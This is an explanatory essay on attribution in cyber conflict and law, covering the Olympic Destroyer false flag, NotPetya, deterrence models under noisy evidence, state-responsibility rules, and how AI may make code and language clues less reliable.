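# Do War, Arms Control, Markets and Sport Depend on Knowing Who Acted, and Does AI Undermine That?

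## What attribution is and why rule-bound contests use it

Attribution means establishing who is behind an act. A detective attributes a shooting when she matches the bullet to a gun and the gun to the person who fired it. A government attributes a cyberattack when it decides which hackers, and which state if any, broke into a network. Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution is at the core of nearly all coercion and deterrence, both within and between states. They also argue that it comes in degrees. Investigators reduce the uncertainty, and then someone with authority has to decide whether to act on the evidence. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, political leaders had to make serious decisions while the culprit's identity was still in dispute.

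War, arms control, financial markets and sport all have rules, and enforcing a rule usually means finding whoever broke it. Artificial intelligence affects this because software now does things that rule-makers expected a person to do, such as breaking into networks and placing trades.

### Contests with rules

In an adversarial institution, parties pursue opposed aims under shared rules. Markets, trials, elections and sports are the usual examples, and war is one to the extent that the laws of war govern it. People may do things inside these institutions that would be wrong outside them. In the Kenan Institute for Ethics' *Does competition bring out the worst in us?*, the philosopher Wayne Norman points out that a boxer may punch his opponent in the mouth and a businessman may try to drive his rival out of business.

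Philosophers disagree about how well justified this permission is. Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000) examines the usual defences that lawyers, managers and officials offer for harmful conduct (the rules of the game, fair play, consent, good results overall) and finds them weaker than people suppose. Applbaum argues that an institution cannot ordinarily create a moral permission just by creating a role. In one of his examples, a used-car buyer fully expects the dealer to lie about the car's defects but has not thereby consented to the lie.

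Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, views competition more favorably but concedes most of this. He argues that the contest gives its players "a set of highly specific exemptions from particular moral obligations", and that the exemptions hold because the contest benefits people outside it. Price competition, for example, hurts sellers but helps buyers. The exemptions are therefore justified only while the contest follows the rules that keep it useful.

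Heath also explains why the rules need enforcement. If every runner in a footrace trains four hours a day, the most talented runner probably still wins, as she would have if nobody had trained, but all the runners have spent time and effort. Society encourages this anyway because spectators get a better race. Steroids create the same pressure, since once one runner takes them, the others must follow or lose, but they also damage the runners' health. Because the wish to win pushes runners towards both training and drugs, only a rule backed by testing keeps the training and excludes the drugs.

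Markets can fail in the same way. In 1994, shortly after Hungary privatised its food industry, paprika makers ground up old paint, much of it lead-based, and mixed it into the spice to improve the colour. Honest makers had to match the colour or lose sales, and lead poisoning spread through the country. Officials eventually ordered all the paprika in Hungary off the shelves and destroyed it. This stopped the poisoning, so enforcement is possible without attribution, but it also destroyed the stock of any maker who had not adulterated the spice.

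By convention, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do in war, which is partly why its units wear national insignia. The soldiers who entered Ukraine in March 2014 wore none, and Russia at first denied involvement. Until someone disproves such a denial, nobody can apply the laws of war to the state that gave the orders.

### Three steps

It helps to divide attribution into three steps, because an investigator can succeed at one and fail at another:

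- Origin: the machine, account, place or material from which the act came.
- Answerable party: the person, company or state that the rules hold responsible for the act, whether or not it meant the act.
- Culpability: fault in a mind, which may be intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence.

A British criminal case from 2003 shows how far apart these can be. In September 2001 an attack severely slowed the web systems of the Port of Houston, in Texas, and prosecutors charged Aaron Caffrey, a teenager from Dorset. The Register's *Caffrey acquittal a setback for cybercrime prosecutions* (2003) reported that both sides at his trial agreed the attack had come from his home PC. The prosecution also alleged that he was targeting a woman who had been rude about his American girlfriend in a chatroom, according to Arthur (2003) in *Teenage hacker cleared of crashing Houston's computer system*.

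Caffrey answered that other hackers had taken over his computer with a Trojan, a malicious program disguised as a harmless one, and had planted the evidence. Forensic examiners found attack tools on the machine but no trace of a Trojan. The defence claimed that a Trojan could wipe itself, while a prosecution expert testified that no such technology existed. The jury unanimously acquitted him after three hours.

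The origin of the attack was undisputed, but the prosecution still could not prove a guilty mind. English juries give no reasons, so exactly what the jurors doubted is unknown. Brenner, Carrier and Henninger (2004), in *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases*, list two uses for the argument: it can raise a reasonable doubt about the charge, and it can negate *mens rea*, the guilty mind that many crimes require. Caffrey's story did both, because a man whose computer is controlled by a stranger has neither launched the attack nor intended it. One of the prosecution's experts feared that the verdict would lead to many more such defences, but the Trojan defence did not become a mainstream strategy in the criminal courts over the following decade. The case is best read as showing that there is a gap between tracing an attack and proving guilt, not that juries usually acquit because of it.

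Evidence alone often cannot settle the middle step. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, divides the subject differently (the machine, the human at the keyboard, the party ultimately responsible) and illustrates it with an invented attack on a US military computer. The traffic comes from the PC of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas, which George controls from a computer in Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who complained about the facility that George then attacked. Good forensic work might trace the attack to George, but Lin thinks a plausible case exists for holding Greece, China, the crime group or Russia responsible, and that without an agreed convention the choice comes down to policy and political judgment.

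Where a convention exists, this step can be almost automatic. Lin's example is a warship that fires a missile at another country's ship in peacetime. The victim holds the ship's state responsible without first examining the captain's intentions. If that state blames a rogue captain, it has to make the case itself, for instance by prosecuting him, paying reparations or handing over his orders.

Rule-makers can go further and hold people responsible for an outcome without proof of fault. This is called strict liability, and anti-doping rules in sport rely on it heavily. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, explain that strict liability is attractive because it requires less information. An authority need only measure the harm, whereas under a fault rule it must also work out what proper conduct would have been and whether the defendant met that standard.

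### What attribution is for

Attribution serves three purposes in a contest with rules, one of which is deterrence. Lin notes that nobody can punish an offender they can't identify, and without punishment it is hard to discourage the next offender.

Another purpose of attribution is to direct punishment or redress to the right party. Polinsky and Shavell explain that society can leave car accidents and broken contracts to private lawsuits because the victims normally know whom to sue. Burglary victims usually do not, so the public pays for police.

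Attribution also helps keep retaliation off the innocent, which matters most between states. In 1998 the US Department of Defense discovered intruders taking sensitive data from military networks. The United States was then preparing for possible military action against Iraq, and the attacks appeared to come from Abu Dhabi. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that investigators first blamed Iraq, and the US even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

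### When a threat deters

How good does attribution have to be? Suppose a party is considering whether to break a rule. Let G be its gain from doing so and S the penalty if the punisher blames it. Let q be the chance that the punisher blames the party when it is guilty, and r the chance that the punisher blames it when it is innocent. Breaking the rule brings the gain G and an expected penalty of q × S. Keeping the rule brings no gain but still an expected penalty of r × S. The real price of breaking the rule is the difference between the two penalties, so the threat works when

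(q − r) × S > G

Suppose an attack is worth 10 to the attacker and retaliation would mean a loss of 50. If q is 0.5 and r is 0.1, attacking raises the expected penalty by 0.4 × 50 = 20, which is more than 10, so the attacker is deterred. If attribution worsens and q falls to 0.25 while r rises to 0.15, attacking raises the expected penalty by only 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the attack becomes worthwhile even though the penalty is the same. To restore deterrence by threats alone, the defender would have to raise the penalty above 100. If q and r were equal, no penalty would be large enough.

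False blame weakens deterrence as much as missed blame does. If q stays at 0.5, as in the good case, the punisher catches the guilty as often as before. But if r rises to 0.35, attacking adds only 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 to the expected punishment, and deterrence fails. Someone who will probably be punished anyway has less reason to refrain. Polinsky and Shavell give the same result for courts and credit it to the economist Ivan Png. In their formula, wrongful convictions reduce deterrence in the same way as wrongful acquittals. Baliga and colleagues derive a version for conflict between states, in which an attacker strikes only if its gain exceeds the rise in its chance of facing retaliation.

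It is safest for r to count only the blame a party risks by staying innocent, not the blame it risks whatever it does. The model in Baliga and colleagues has this built in, because its r comes from false alarms, when the defender sees an attack and there was none. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, gives a reason for the distinction, using the example of a man thinking of robbing a bank. If he decides against it, he cannot be convicted of that robbery, because it never happens. He might still go to prison for someone else's robbery, but he runs that risk whatever he does, so it does not affect his choice. Similarly, a speed camera that misreads speeds weakens the reason to drive slowly, but one that misreads number plates does not, at least directly. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) reply that Lando's claim holds only in very limited circumstances and that wrongful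 convictions do generally lower deterrence. *The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence* disputes the traditional view on a different ground from Lando's, arguing that false and missed blame generally do not have equal effects.

Blaming the wrong party for a real attack still does harm, but mostly by lowering q for the party that did it. Lando thinks this effect is small in ordinary crime. Even on generous assumptions, he estimates that ending every wrongful conviction would raise the expected sanction by only about three percentage points. He makes an exception for offenders who deliberately frame someone else. Between states, this is called a false flag, and the standard example is the 2018 cyberattack Olympic Destroyer. There is also reason to expect a larger effect between states than in ordinary crime, because a victim state often has only a handful of plausible suspects, so suspicion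 of one takes a good deal of pressure off the others.

Baliga and colleagues argue that if one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after each incident and suspects everyone else less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more as well. A policy of deterring only one or two chosen rivals therefore looks weak, because every attacker it ignores also draws suspicion away from those rivals.

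A defender can't fix this by demanding more proof, because a stricter standard protects the innocent but also lets off more of the guilty. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) considers an alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate, and frames the choice as a trade-off between the credibility of the threat and the risk of escalation over an attack that never happened. Only better evidence improves q and r together. Even that can backfire in Baliga and colleagues' model, where detecting more attacks whose author is hard to identify can weaken deterrence.

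AI could move these numbers either way, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) does not settle which. AI can take in large amounts of complex information, which should help investigators, but attribution gets harder if many attackers use similar AI tools or if AI can copy another attacker's style. Those effects mostly concern origin. AI agents, which are systems that use tools to take many steps towards a goal with little or no human direction, create a separate problem for culpability. An agent may do something that the person who started it never intended, and then investigators may trace the act perfectly and still find nobody with a guilty mind. That would matter less for a navy than for a criminal court, because a state is responsible for what its warship does, whatever the captain intended. The question for each institution is therefore which of the three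 steps its rules need, and whether AI makes that step harder.

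## Olympic Destroyer, 2018: naming an attacker who planted false clues

On the evening of 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, computers that supported the Games began shutting down and would not restart properly. Attackers had released a wiper, a program that erases data and disables machines, which researchers later named Olympic Destroyer. The Olympic website went down, so many spectators could not print their tickets and some seats stayed empty. Reporters at the ceremony lost Wi-Fi. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), puts the damage at thousands of computers belonging to the organising committee and an IT supplier. The wiper stole usernames and passwords from each machine it reached and added them to its own code, so it got better at spreading as it went.

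### Clues pointing three ways

Analysts usually start by comparing new malware with older malware. Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, published its comparison on 26 February, and the similarities pointed to three countries.

Some clues pointed to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking team. Olympic Destroyer looked for a file with almost the same name as one that a Lazarus offshoot had used when it attacked a bank in Bangladesh. Olympic Destroyer and the offshoot's malware also both wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, and Talos knew of no other malware that did this.

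Other resemblances pointed to China. The security firm Intezer told SecurityWeek that it had found code fragments "uniquely linked" to three Chinese groups. In one comparison, 18.5 per cent of the code matched a Chinese group's password-stealing tool. But that tool derives from Mimikatz, a free and publicly available program, so the match may only mean that both groups borrowed from it. A function for generating encryption keys was harder to explain this way, because Intezer had seen it only in one Chinese group's code.

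Olympic Destroyer also spread much like NotPetya, a destructive 2017 attack on Ukraine that Western governments blamed on Russia. The new program contained pieces of a leaked hacking tool that NotPetya had used, but never ran them. Talos suspected the attackers had included them to mislead analysts.

Talos found the evidence too contradictory for a firm attribution. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* explains why others were more confident. An analyst who accepts weak enough similarities can use the same code to build a coherent case against North Korea, China or Russia.

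### The forged record

The best clue against North Korea was less visible. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in most programs they build, listing the tools used and their versions. Analysts call this undocumented record the Rich header. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian anti-virus company, found that the record in Olympic Destroyer's wiper was identical to the one in a Lazarus file. Taken at face value, the match meant that the same people had built both programs on the same set-up.

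Kaspersky's researchers then checked the record against the wiper it was supposed to describe, as they reported on the company's blog, Securelist. The record listed Visual Studio 6, a very old version of Microsoft's software. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and began with startup code that only the 2010 version produces. When the researchers built similar code with the 2010 version, they got a completely different record. Somebody had copied the record from the North Korean file into the wiper.

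Two other details were consistent with a forgery. The North Korean attackers had protected their malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, but Olympic Destroyer used "123", according to Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018). Kaspersky also found a second copy of the wiper, which someone in France had uploaded to a virus-scanning service on the day of the attack. This copy had what looked like a genuine record and lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutdown. The researchers guess that the attackers built it in a hurry and forgot to add the forged record.

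Kaspersky noticed the match on 13 February and published its disproof on 8 March, less than four weeks later. Anyone with the file and Microsoft's tools could repeat the test, which matters because some readers might discount a Russian company's argument that North Korea was framed. The test could not show who framed North Korea, since anyone with a copy of the Lazarus file could have copied the record. In the Reuters report that SBS carried, Kaspersky's researcher was certain of the forgery but did not know who was behind the hack.

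### Who named Russia, and how

About two weeks after the attack, before the Games closed, the Washington Post published a story that the South China Morning Post reprinted as *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018). In it, anonymous American intelligence officials said that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was responsible and had used North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame. They cited a February intelligence report, according to which the GRU had access to as many as 300 Olympic computers early that month.

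The public could not check any of this because the evidence was classified. Schneier (2018) made that objection at once in *Russians Hacked the Olympics*. He also doubted the suggested motive, revenge for Russia's ban from the Games over doping. Blaming North Korea made more sense to him as an attempt to disrupt something between the two Koreas and the United States, though he added that he did not know.

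On 15 October 2020, 32 months after the attack, a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, which security researchers call Sandworm. Prosecutors allege that two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, wrote parts of Olympic Destroyer, and that the group studied Lazarus malware in the months before the attack to imitate it. Shortly after releasing the wiper, members of the group allegedly logged into a server in Moscow to look for news of the attack.

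The indictment relies very little on code similarity. The prosecutors did not explain how they got their evidence, but the details suggest access to accounts and servers. They knew, for instance, that an officer named Anatoliy Kovalev drafted a fake email from an Olympic official on 28 November 2017, that the group sent it later that day with one change, and that it then deleted the email. They also linked the malware to another officer, Artem Ochichenko, who had allegedly set up email accounts to target the Games' official timekeepers, using infrastructure that the group also used for the wiper attack.

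In *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), the U.S. Department of Justice thanks Google, Facebook, Twitter and Cisco, and the authorities of South Korea, Ukraine, Georgia, New Zealand and Britain. Company records and foreign intelligence therefore probably supplied much of the evidence. According to the same document, the charges are allegations and the defendants are presumed innocent. In *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*, Demers told reporters that the attempt to blame North Korea had failed and that independent researchers had also traced the attack to Sandworm. Britain also condemned the GRU. Its cyber security agency judged that the aim was to sabotage the running of the Games, according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*.

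So the evidence that everybody could check exposed the forgery without naming a culprit, and the evidence that named a culprit was mostly secret.

### Attribution by degrees

Many writers on cyber security used to think that attributing attacks like this was close to impossible. Internet traffic carries a return address, but an attacker can send it through hijacked or rented computers. These writers blamed the Internet's design and thought only a redesign could fully fix the problem. The former US intelligence chief Mike McConnell called for one in 2010.

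David Clark and Susan Landau were more careful in *Untangling Attribution* (2011). They argued that "the attribution problem" is several problems, because one may want to know who owns a machine, where it is, or which person is responsible for what it did. They thought attacks through a chain of machines were especially hard to attribute, since finding one machine only leads to the next. Rid and Buchanan cite the paper as an example of treating attribution as either solvable or not, which seems a little unfair. Olympic Destroyer supports the distinction between locating a machine and identifying its user. The attackers controlled the supplier's network through a server in France, and finding that server would not have shown who was using it.

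Rid and Buchanan think the older view is too narrow because it treats attribution as tracing traffic. Their alternative, the Q Model, has three levels. At the tactical level, investigators work out how the intrusion happened. At the operational level, analysts combine technical and other information into competing explanations of what the attack was and what kind of attacker would have carried it out. At the strategic level, senior officials decide who is responsible and why they did it, testing the analysts' conclusions before acting on them. Work can start at any level, and findings at one level change the questions at the others. Certainty tends to fall from the tactical level to the strategic, since log files can show how an intruder got in but rarely why.

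Investigators draw on several kinds of evidence, and these differ in how easily an attacker can fake them.

Infrastructure means the servers, accounts and domain names behind an attack. Attackers reuse them to save money and effort, which links one operation to another, and the company that rents out a server may have records of its use. Code can also link attacks, but it is stronger evidence when the code is rare. Researchers were reasonably sure that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, also wrote a later program called Duqu, because the two shared key parts that were not in circulation. Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, is so widely used that finding it in an attack does little to identify the attacker.

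An attacker's working hours can help identify them. In a 2014 case against Chinese army hackers, American prosecutors alleged that the group's servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to fake.

Intelligence sources, such as intercepted calls, informants and satellite images, are much harder for an attacker to control. In 1998, the year of the intrusions wrongly blamed on Iraq, American investigators also found other intruders in the networks of the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. They attributed these intrusions to Russia with reasonable confidence only after adding such intelligence, including old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan think capable states will always do better than private companies at attribution,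 mainly because states have these sources.

Political context narrows the list of suspects but seldom identifies the attacker. Russia had an obvious grievance in 2018, yet by the prosecutors' account the group began preparing its phishing emails about a month before the International Olympic Committee banned the Russian team. The ban was probably foreseeable by then, after years of doping inquiries, so the grievance remains a plausible motive. But Schneier inferred a different motive from the same context.

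Hackers wear no insignia, so investigators often identify the organisation behind an attack by first identifying a person. In 2014 the security firm CrowdStrike traced the online name "cpyy" to Chen Ping, whose photo album showed military hats and a building in Shanghai that turned out to be the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. The 2020 indictment uses the same approach with six people. It also covers all three steps of attribution, identifying servers as the origin and Russia as the responsible party, and alleging that the officers knew what they were doing.

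Rid and Buchanan summarize their position as "attribution is what states make of it". A government spends more on an investigation when the damage is greater, and it chooses whether and when to publish. In the Olympic case, officials were confident enough to brief a newspaper in February 2018, but the government did not make a detailed accusation under its own name until October 2020. South Korea, the host, confirmed the attack at the time but would not say whether Russia was behind it. Publishing an accusation also raises the question of what the law then allows, as it did with NotPetya.

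Rid and Buchanan's claim that adversaries reliably make mistakes is weaker than the rest of their argument. Kaspersky's second sample is a good example of such a mistake, but in most published cases somebody found the attacker, so we can't use them to estimate how many attackers made no mistake that anybody noticed.

### Deterrence when the evidence is noisy

Russia's choice of scapegoat makes sense in Baliga and colleagues' model, which has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to strike. The defender then sees a signal, which may be "business as usual" or evidence that points, more or less reliably, to a particular attacker. The defender can see an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong attacker.

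Each attacker weighs its gain against the added risk of retaliation, as in the formula for when a threat deters. The new part is the defender's decision. Let β be the defender's estimate, after seeing the signal, that a given suspect is guilty. Let y be what the defender gains by hitting a guilty party, on a scale where hitting an innocent one costs 1. The defender retaliates when

y > 1 − β

A defender with y = 0.25 therefore needs to be more than 75 per cent sure. The estimate β depends on the forensic evidence and on how often each suspect is known to attack. North Korea was known for hacking Sony Pictures and other targets, so ambiguous evidence counted more heavily against it and less heavily against Russia. If attackers in the model can imitate each other, they are most likely to copy those that attack often and those whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. North Korea fits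 at least the first description.

This shielding effect does not escalate without limit, because suspicion is relative. If every attacker became twice as aggressive, each would be as suspect as before and face as much retaliation.

Better evidence usually helps the defender. In the model, fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence. Detecting more attacks does too, provided the defender remains as good at telling the attackers apart. Missing an attack is better for deterrence than detecting it and being unable to attribute it to the right party. But two kinds of improvement can weaken deterrence.

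The first is detecting more attacks that are hard to identify. In Baliga and colleagues' invented example, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran then gets better at noticing Israeli attacks, but the newly noticed ones look Saudi:

| Who attacked | Iran notices nothing | Evidence looks Israeli | Evidence looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
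| Israel, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked it. Before the improvement, Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, and one that looks Israeli is 76 per cent likely to be Israeli, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

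After the improvement, if attack rates stay the same, evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is right only 38 per cent of the time. Iran stops acting on it, so Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. As a result, evidence pointing to Israel is right only 62 per cent of the time. Iran stops acting on that too, and Israel also starts attacking at every opportunity. Iran now notices more attacks than before but deters none of them.

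The second kind of improvement that can backfire is refining a signal that was already good enough to act on. Suppose the United States faces only North Korea and will retaliate if it is at least half sure. An attack leaves traces of North Korean servers three times in four, and the same traces appear one time in four when nothing has happened. With these numbers, North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Koreans use, and they find it in a quarter of attacks.

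Finding the snippet proves guilt. Server traces without the snippet are now weaker evidence, because analysts might have found it in a real attack. If North Korea still attacked at the old rate, these traces would imply only a 40 per cent chance that it was guilty. The United States holds back more often, and North Korea's rate of attack rises from a quarter to a third.

These numbers are made up, so the examples show that the effects are possible, not that they are common. The model also assumes that attackers know roughly how good the defender's evidence is. One remedy in the model is for the defender to commit in advance to a retaliation policy, which may mean not retaliating when the evidence is especially ambiguous. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky likewise advise policymakers to retaliate forcefully when the information is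 good and to accept that some attacks will go unpunished.

### What AI does to the clues

If the prosecutors are right that the GRU officers studied Lazarus malware for months, planting a false clue took a lot of work in 2018. AI models can now read and imitate unfamiliar code quickly, so more attackers can probably carry out this kind of deception.

Clues from language look especially vulnerable to AI. In 2014 Kaspersky's researchers linked a spying operation to Spanish speakers partly because its code contained slang they thought a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. A language model can supply slang to anybody, and it can remove the typing errors that investigators take as a sign of an inexperienced attacker.

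Shared AI tools could also make attackers harder to tell apart, as Mimikatz already does. In Baliga and colleagues' terms, the defender would still detect the attacks but identify fewer of the attackers, which is roughly what went wrong for Iran.

It is less clear whether AI helps forgers more than the analysts trying to catch them. Kaspersky exposed the copied record because it contradicted the rest of the program. A careful forger could use AI to look for such contradictions before releasing the malware, but analysts can use it to look for any he missed. An attacker in a hurry would still make mistakes like the second sample, whatever tools he had.

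AI weakens the evidence in the indictment much less. Writing code in a North Korean style does not erase a login to a server in Moscow, a record at an email provider or a conversation that an intelligence agency intercepted. An attacker who uses a commercial AI service even leaves more evidence, because the company keeps logs, as a Chinese espionage campaign showed in 2025. If code becomes a less reliable clue, attribution will depend more on governments and companies with private records and less on outside analysts with a copy of the malware. Schneier's complaint that nobody could check the evidence would then apply to more cases.

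## NotPetya, 2017: what the law allows once a state is named

On 27 June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to the rest of the world. Attackers had broken into the company that makes M.E.Doc, software that businesses in Ukraine use to send tax and invoice data to the government, and had hidden a back door in the software's updates. Customers' computers, including a server in the Ukrainian office of the American drug company Merck, downloaded the updates automatically. According to *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), a New Jersey Appellate Division ruling on Merck's insurance, NotPetya reached about 10,000 of the company's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end.

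NotPetya scrambled files and then displayed a demand for money. The demand was a disguise, though some victims paid. According to the Australian Government's *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia*, the attack disrupted services in Ukraine including banking, power, airports and the metro. It also spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the oil company Rosneft. The security firm ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage fell in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), but losses elsewhere were also large. The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million, and Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, later confirmed an estimate of more than $10 billion for the whole attack.

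On 15 February 2018 Britain publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The United States did the same a few hours later, and Australia and other governments joined them. In its *Statement from the Press Secretary*, the White House described the attack as part of a Kremlin effort to destabilise Ukraine, called it "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised "international consequences". Russia's embassy in London replied that Britain's accusation was "not backed by any evidence" (TASS, *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia*, 2018).

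Only the United States promised consequences in its statement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018). When a reporter asked what they would be, an official answered, "We are not going to forecast our moves", according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). In March 2018 the US Treasury cited NotPetya when it sanctioned Russian intelligence agencies and officers. The European Union sanctioned a unit of the GRU in July 2020, and the American indictment over Olympic Destroyer that October also covered NotPetya. But Russia has paid no compensation, and no state has taken it to an international court over the attack.

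The White House also did not say which rule of international law Russia had broken. A government that wants to go beyond sanctions needs a legal case, which must identify both the culprit and the rule it broke.

### From blame to legal responsibility

Chen, Coco and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attribution in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025). Technical attribution uses forensic tools to find an operation's origin, methods and infrastructure. Political attribution is a public declaration of blame, which often relies on intelligence. Legal attribution assigns the act to a state under international law. Nicholas Tsagourias and Michael Farrell also distinguish technical from legal attribution in *Cyber Attribution* (2020).

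The statements of February 2018 were political attributions. They may well have been correct, but declaring blame does not give anyone a legal right to retaliate. That right requires legal attribution, which establishes who is responsible under the law.

The main rules come from the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. Its articles never became a treaty, but courts and governments treat the ones on attribution as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when two things are true:

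- The conduct, which may be an action or a failure to act, is attributable to the state.
- The conduct breaches one of the state's international obligations.

Neither condition in itself requires a guilty mind. Unless the particular obligation mentions a mental element, the commission writes, "it is only the act of a State that matters". Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group, but that intent is part of the second condition, breach, and does not change the first, attribution. If Russian officers released NotPetya, Russia could not escape attribution by proving that they meant to hit only Ukraine.

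The second condition is harder to meet here, at least for countries other than Ukraine. Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation that damages computers abroad breaks a rule protecting sovereignty. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued in May 2018 that international law currently has no such specific rule for cyber operations. A separate rule forbids states from coercing one another in their internal affairs, but it is difficult to see what disabling a drug company's computers would have coerced the United States to do. Ukraine, which lost basic services, has a much stronger claim.

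### When a hacker's act becomes a state's act

Article 4 covers state organs, which include armed forces and intelligence agencies. Whatever they do in an official capacity is an act of the state, even when they disobey orders. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military officer who uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid without permission. His state is responsible, though it would not be if he broke into a network purely to enrich himself. The GRU is a state organ, so if it released NotPetya, the release is legally attributable to Russia.

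It is harder to hold a state responsible for private hackers. States are not normally responsible for what private people do, but Article 8 makes an exception when people act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák, in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission’s Articles on State Responsibility*, argues that these are three separate tests, although lawyers often merge them. Instructions are the simplest. A state that tells hackers to attack a target is responsible for the attack, but generally not for anything they do beyond what it asked. Direction means that the state guides the work over a longer period without giving express orders each time. Most of the legal debate is about control, which two international courts have defined differently.

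The stricter definition comes from Nicaragua's case against the United States at the International Court of Justice. The United States had financed and supplied the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government and had committed abuses. The court ruled in 1986 that the contras' heavy dependence on American support did not make all their acts American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct in supporting the rebels.

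The looser definition comes from the 1999 appeal judgment in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried for war crimes. The judges had to decide whether the fighting in Bosnia was an international conflict, which depended on Yugoslavia's relationship with Bosnian Serb forces. They held that "overall control" was enough. A state has overall control when it not only pays and equips an armed group but also helps plan and supervise its military operations. Nobody has to show that the state controlled each operation.

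The table applies the rules to an invented attack.

| Who releases the malware | Is the state responsible for the attack? |
|---|---|
| Its military hackers, on orders | Yes, under Article 4 |
| Its military hackers, on duty but against orders | Yes, because they act in an official capacity |
| A private group that it told to attack this target | Yes, under Article 8 |
| An organised group that it funds and helps to plan, without controlling this attack | No under effective control; probably yes under overall control |
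| A group that it merely funds, shelters or encourages | No under either test |

Chen and colleagues report that most courts and scholars prefer effective control, and that overall control is not yet the law for cyber operations. The International Law Commission also points out that the Tadić judges were deciding an individual's criminal responsibility, not a state's.

Even if neither control test is met, a state may still be responsible for its own failure to act. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters without finding that Albania had laid them. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. In Chen and colleagues' report, the European contributors argue that a state likewise has a duty to stop a wrongful cyber operation that is using its infrastructure. This is probably the most promising way around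 the control tests, because the victim would not have to prove who gave the orders. The victim would still have to show that the state knew or should have known about the attack and could have stopped it.

All these rules assume that the actors are people. The commission notes that a state can act only through human beings. This makes the rules harder to apply when an AI agent carries out most of an attack.

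### Hitting back, and the price of a mistake

A victim can always respond with measures that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats. Countermeasures go further, because the victim breaks an obligation that it owes to the wrongdoer. It might, for example, disable servers in the attacking state, which would otherwise be unlawful. Articles 49 to 54 set the limits:

- The victim may target only the responsible state, and must act in proportion to the injury.
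- It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights.
- It must first demand that the other state comply and, except in urgent cases, give notice and offer to negotiate.
- It should choose measures that it can reverse, and must end them once the other state complies.

A state may use countermeasures to make the other state stop and repair the damage, but not to punish it. This is a problem for deterrence, which relies on the threat of punishment. By February 2018 NotPetya had already done its damage, so countermeasures could have aimed only at winning compensation or ending a wider Russian campaign.

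A state that names the wrong party takes a legal risk as well as a strategic one. Suppose South Korea had believed the forged clues in Olympic Destroyer and disabled computers in North Korea. Without a wrongful act by North Korea to justify this, South Korea could itself have become the wrongdoer, and an honest mistake would probably not have excused it. In terms of Baliga and colleagues' deterrence model, the law makes hitting an innocent party worse for the state that does it.

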